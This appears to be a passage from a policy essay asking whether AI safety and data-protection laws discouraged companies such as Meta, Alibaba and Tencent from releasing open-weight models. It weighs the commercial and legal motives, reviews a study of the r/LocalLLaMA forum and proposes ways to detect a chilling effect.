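Safety probably had some influence too. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training against misuse, which Lambert estimates lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point. Meta also tested the model against its own safety framework and found that it met the thresholds for release. Wang's mention of security would make sense if Muse Wonder did not meet them, but Meta has not said so.

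Legal and safety motives are hard to separate completely here, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If Meta's framework ruled out publishing Muse Wonder, its lawyers might stop a release that its engineers would have risked. But Meta published its first framework of this kind in February 2025, before SB 53 passed.

Kitson suggests that the open releases had a legal motive in Europe, because the AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some paperwork. That could be true of Muse Glimmer, which is small and has a permissive licence. It is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because the exemption does not cover models whose licences require large companies to ask permission. In either case, a company worth over a trillion dollars is unlikely to release a model openly just to avoid writing some technical documentation.

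Meta seems to have closed its best models mainly because they had become worth selling, and secondarily for safety. The evidence for a legal motive is weak. This judgment rests largely on public statements and timing, so a memo from Meta's lawyers could overturn it.

### Alibaba and Qwen4-Max

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the open models scientists use most, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing the weights. Alibaba claimed the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported the launch in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

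This was less of a change than Meta's. Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing smaller models in the same families, and it published Qwen3.5 in February 2026. It sells access to its Max models through its cloud business, one of the largest in China. The simplest explanation for Qwen4-Max is that Alibaba was continuing its earlier practice.

China had proposed export controls on AI a month before the launch, and a cautious company might have preferred to wait for the final rules before publishing weights. If any law influenced Alibaba's decision, it was more likely those controls than a California or EU law. But Alibaba had already kept two earlier models closed, so it didn't need a legal reason to withhold the weights.

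Both cases support the view in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. A company publishes weights to win users, weaken a competitor or attract researchers. Once it has a model that people will pay for, those benefits have to outweigh the lost sales. Amazon's reasons for publishing Ergo were also commercial. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Amazon was offering it as an American alternative to Chinese models.

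### Models withheld from Europe

The clearest case of a law discouraging open release comes from Europe, and that law had little to do with catastrophe. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would release a Llama model able to handle images, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta's main complaint was that data protection law left it unsure whether it could train on Europeans' public posts. It said it would still offer a text-only model in the EU.

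When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence gave no rights to the models that handled images to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Llama 4's licence had the same exclusion in April 2025, and it applied to the whole family because every Llama 4 model could handle images. People in the EU could still use products that others had built on the models. They could also download copies from other people, but they had no licence to use them.

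The Chinese company Tencent went further in December 2024, when it published HunyuanVideo, an open video generator whose licence does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

A restriction like this is much better evidence of deterrence than a fall in the number of releases. Meta released the same model to everyone else on the same day, so cost, competition and the model's abilities cannot explain why it excluded Europeans. Meta must have had a reason specific to Europe, and it said what that reason was.

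These cases are still not evidence about rules against catastrophe. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began after Meta had published both sets of models, and a data protection rule can deter a company from releasing a harmless model. The cases do confirm the critics' general point that an unclear law can keep an open model from people even when it doesn't forbid publication. They also suggest that companies may respond by excluding a region rather than giving up open release altogether. California would be harder to exclude than Europe because many of the developers are based there.

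### What users of open models think of regulation

People who run open models at home and at work have strong views about regulation. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and modify open models on their own computers. The study collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to the end of January 2025, a period that includes the whole debate over SB 1047.

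There were too many posts to read, so the researchers used a program to sort them into 56 topics and chose the 23 relevant to their questions. From those topics, they took the posts with the most comments and discarded irrelevant ones. This left 55 posts about the meaning of openness and the reasons for using open models, and 79 about how people develop them. (These add up to 134, but the paper gives the total as 124 in one place.) One researcher then read the discussions, labelled them by theme, and met regularly with the others to discuss the interpretation.

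The forum's members saw regulation as a threat to openness. They thought the "kill switch" in SB 1047 was incompatible with distributing a model openly. Some thought large companies were using safety as a pretext to get rules that would protect them from competition. Others argued that bad actors would exist whether or not models were available, and that removing models from trusted sites would drive people to unsafe sources such as "a random torrent".

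Some members, however, thought companies were publishing weights early to make legislation harder, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once enough people have copies. If they were right, the threat of a law could temporarily increase open releases just when developers were most worried, and a researcher might mistake the rise for a sign that the law had no effect.

The reasons users gave for not using open models were that the software was hard to install, that closed models were better at many tasks and languages, and that heavy work was cheaper on a company's servers. Lee and colleagues do not list fear of the law as a reason.

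The study is good evidence that active users of open models saw regulation as a deterrent, but it can't establish that the law deterred anyone. Most of the forum's members were using models that others had trained, so they would never have decided whether to publish a large one. The researchers did not count how many members held each view, and choosing the posts with the most comments probably favoured subjects that made people angry. Members of a forum about running models without supervision are also unlikely to favour regulation.

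The kill switch rule in SB 1047, as passed by the Legislature, would not have required anyone to shut down a copy they did not control. But a developer who believed the forum, or who had read only the April draft, might have given up a project that the bill allowed. A chilling effect depends on what people think the law requires, so critics who exaggerated SB 1047 may have contributed to the one they were warning about.

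### How could researchers detect a real effect?

The most direct evidence would be company records showing which models a company had planned to publish, when it changed its mind, and what its lawyers, security staff and sales managers had written beforehand. Companies rarely disclose such records, though some come out in lawsuits. Researchers could also survey developers confidentially about particular models instead of their general opinion of regulation. They would have to do this before the developers decided whether to release the models, because people who oppose a law have a reason to blame it afterwards.

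Training figures could provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's honesty. If developers were avoiding the EU's safety duties, an unusual number of open models would fall just below the threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b are both below it, but two models are too few to establish a pattern, and companies have good reasons to keep training costs down. Researchers would need to find more models just below the threshold after August 2025 than before, which would require developers to publish their training compute. Many do not.

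Release dates could also help reveal a chilling effect. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. If large American companies began waiting longer to publish weights after a law took effect, while smaller and foreign companies did not, the law would be a plausible cause. SB 53 suits this comparison because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But large companies also have more to gain from selling access, and the comparison would have to account for that.

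Researchers are unlikely to learn much about a chilling effect from New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect in January, because its duties resemble California's and the companies it covers operate in both states. A better test would be a law that treated open models more harshly than closed ones in one place but not in another. Europe comes closest to that, so researchers could learn a good deal by checking the licence of every major open model released since 2024 and recording which ones exclude Europeans, when the exclusion began and what reason the developer gave.
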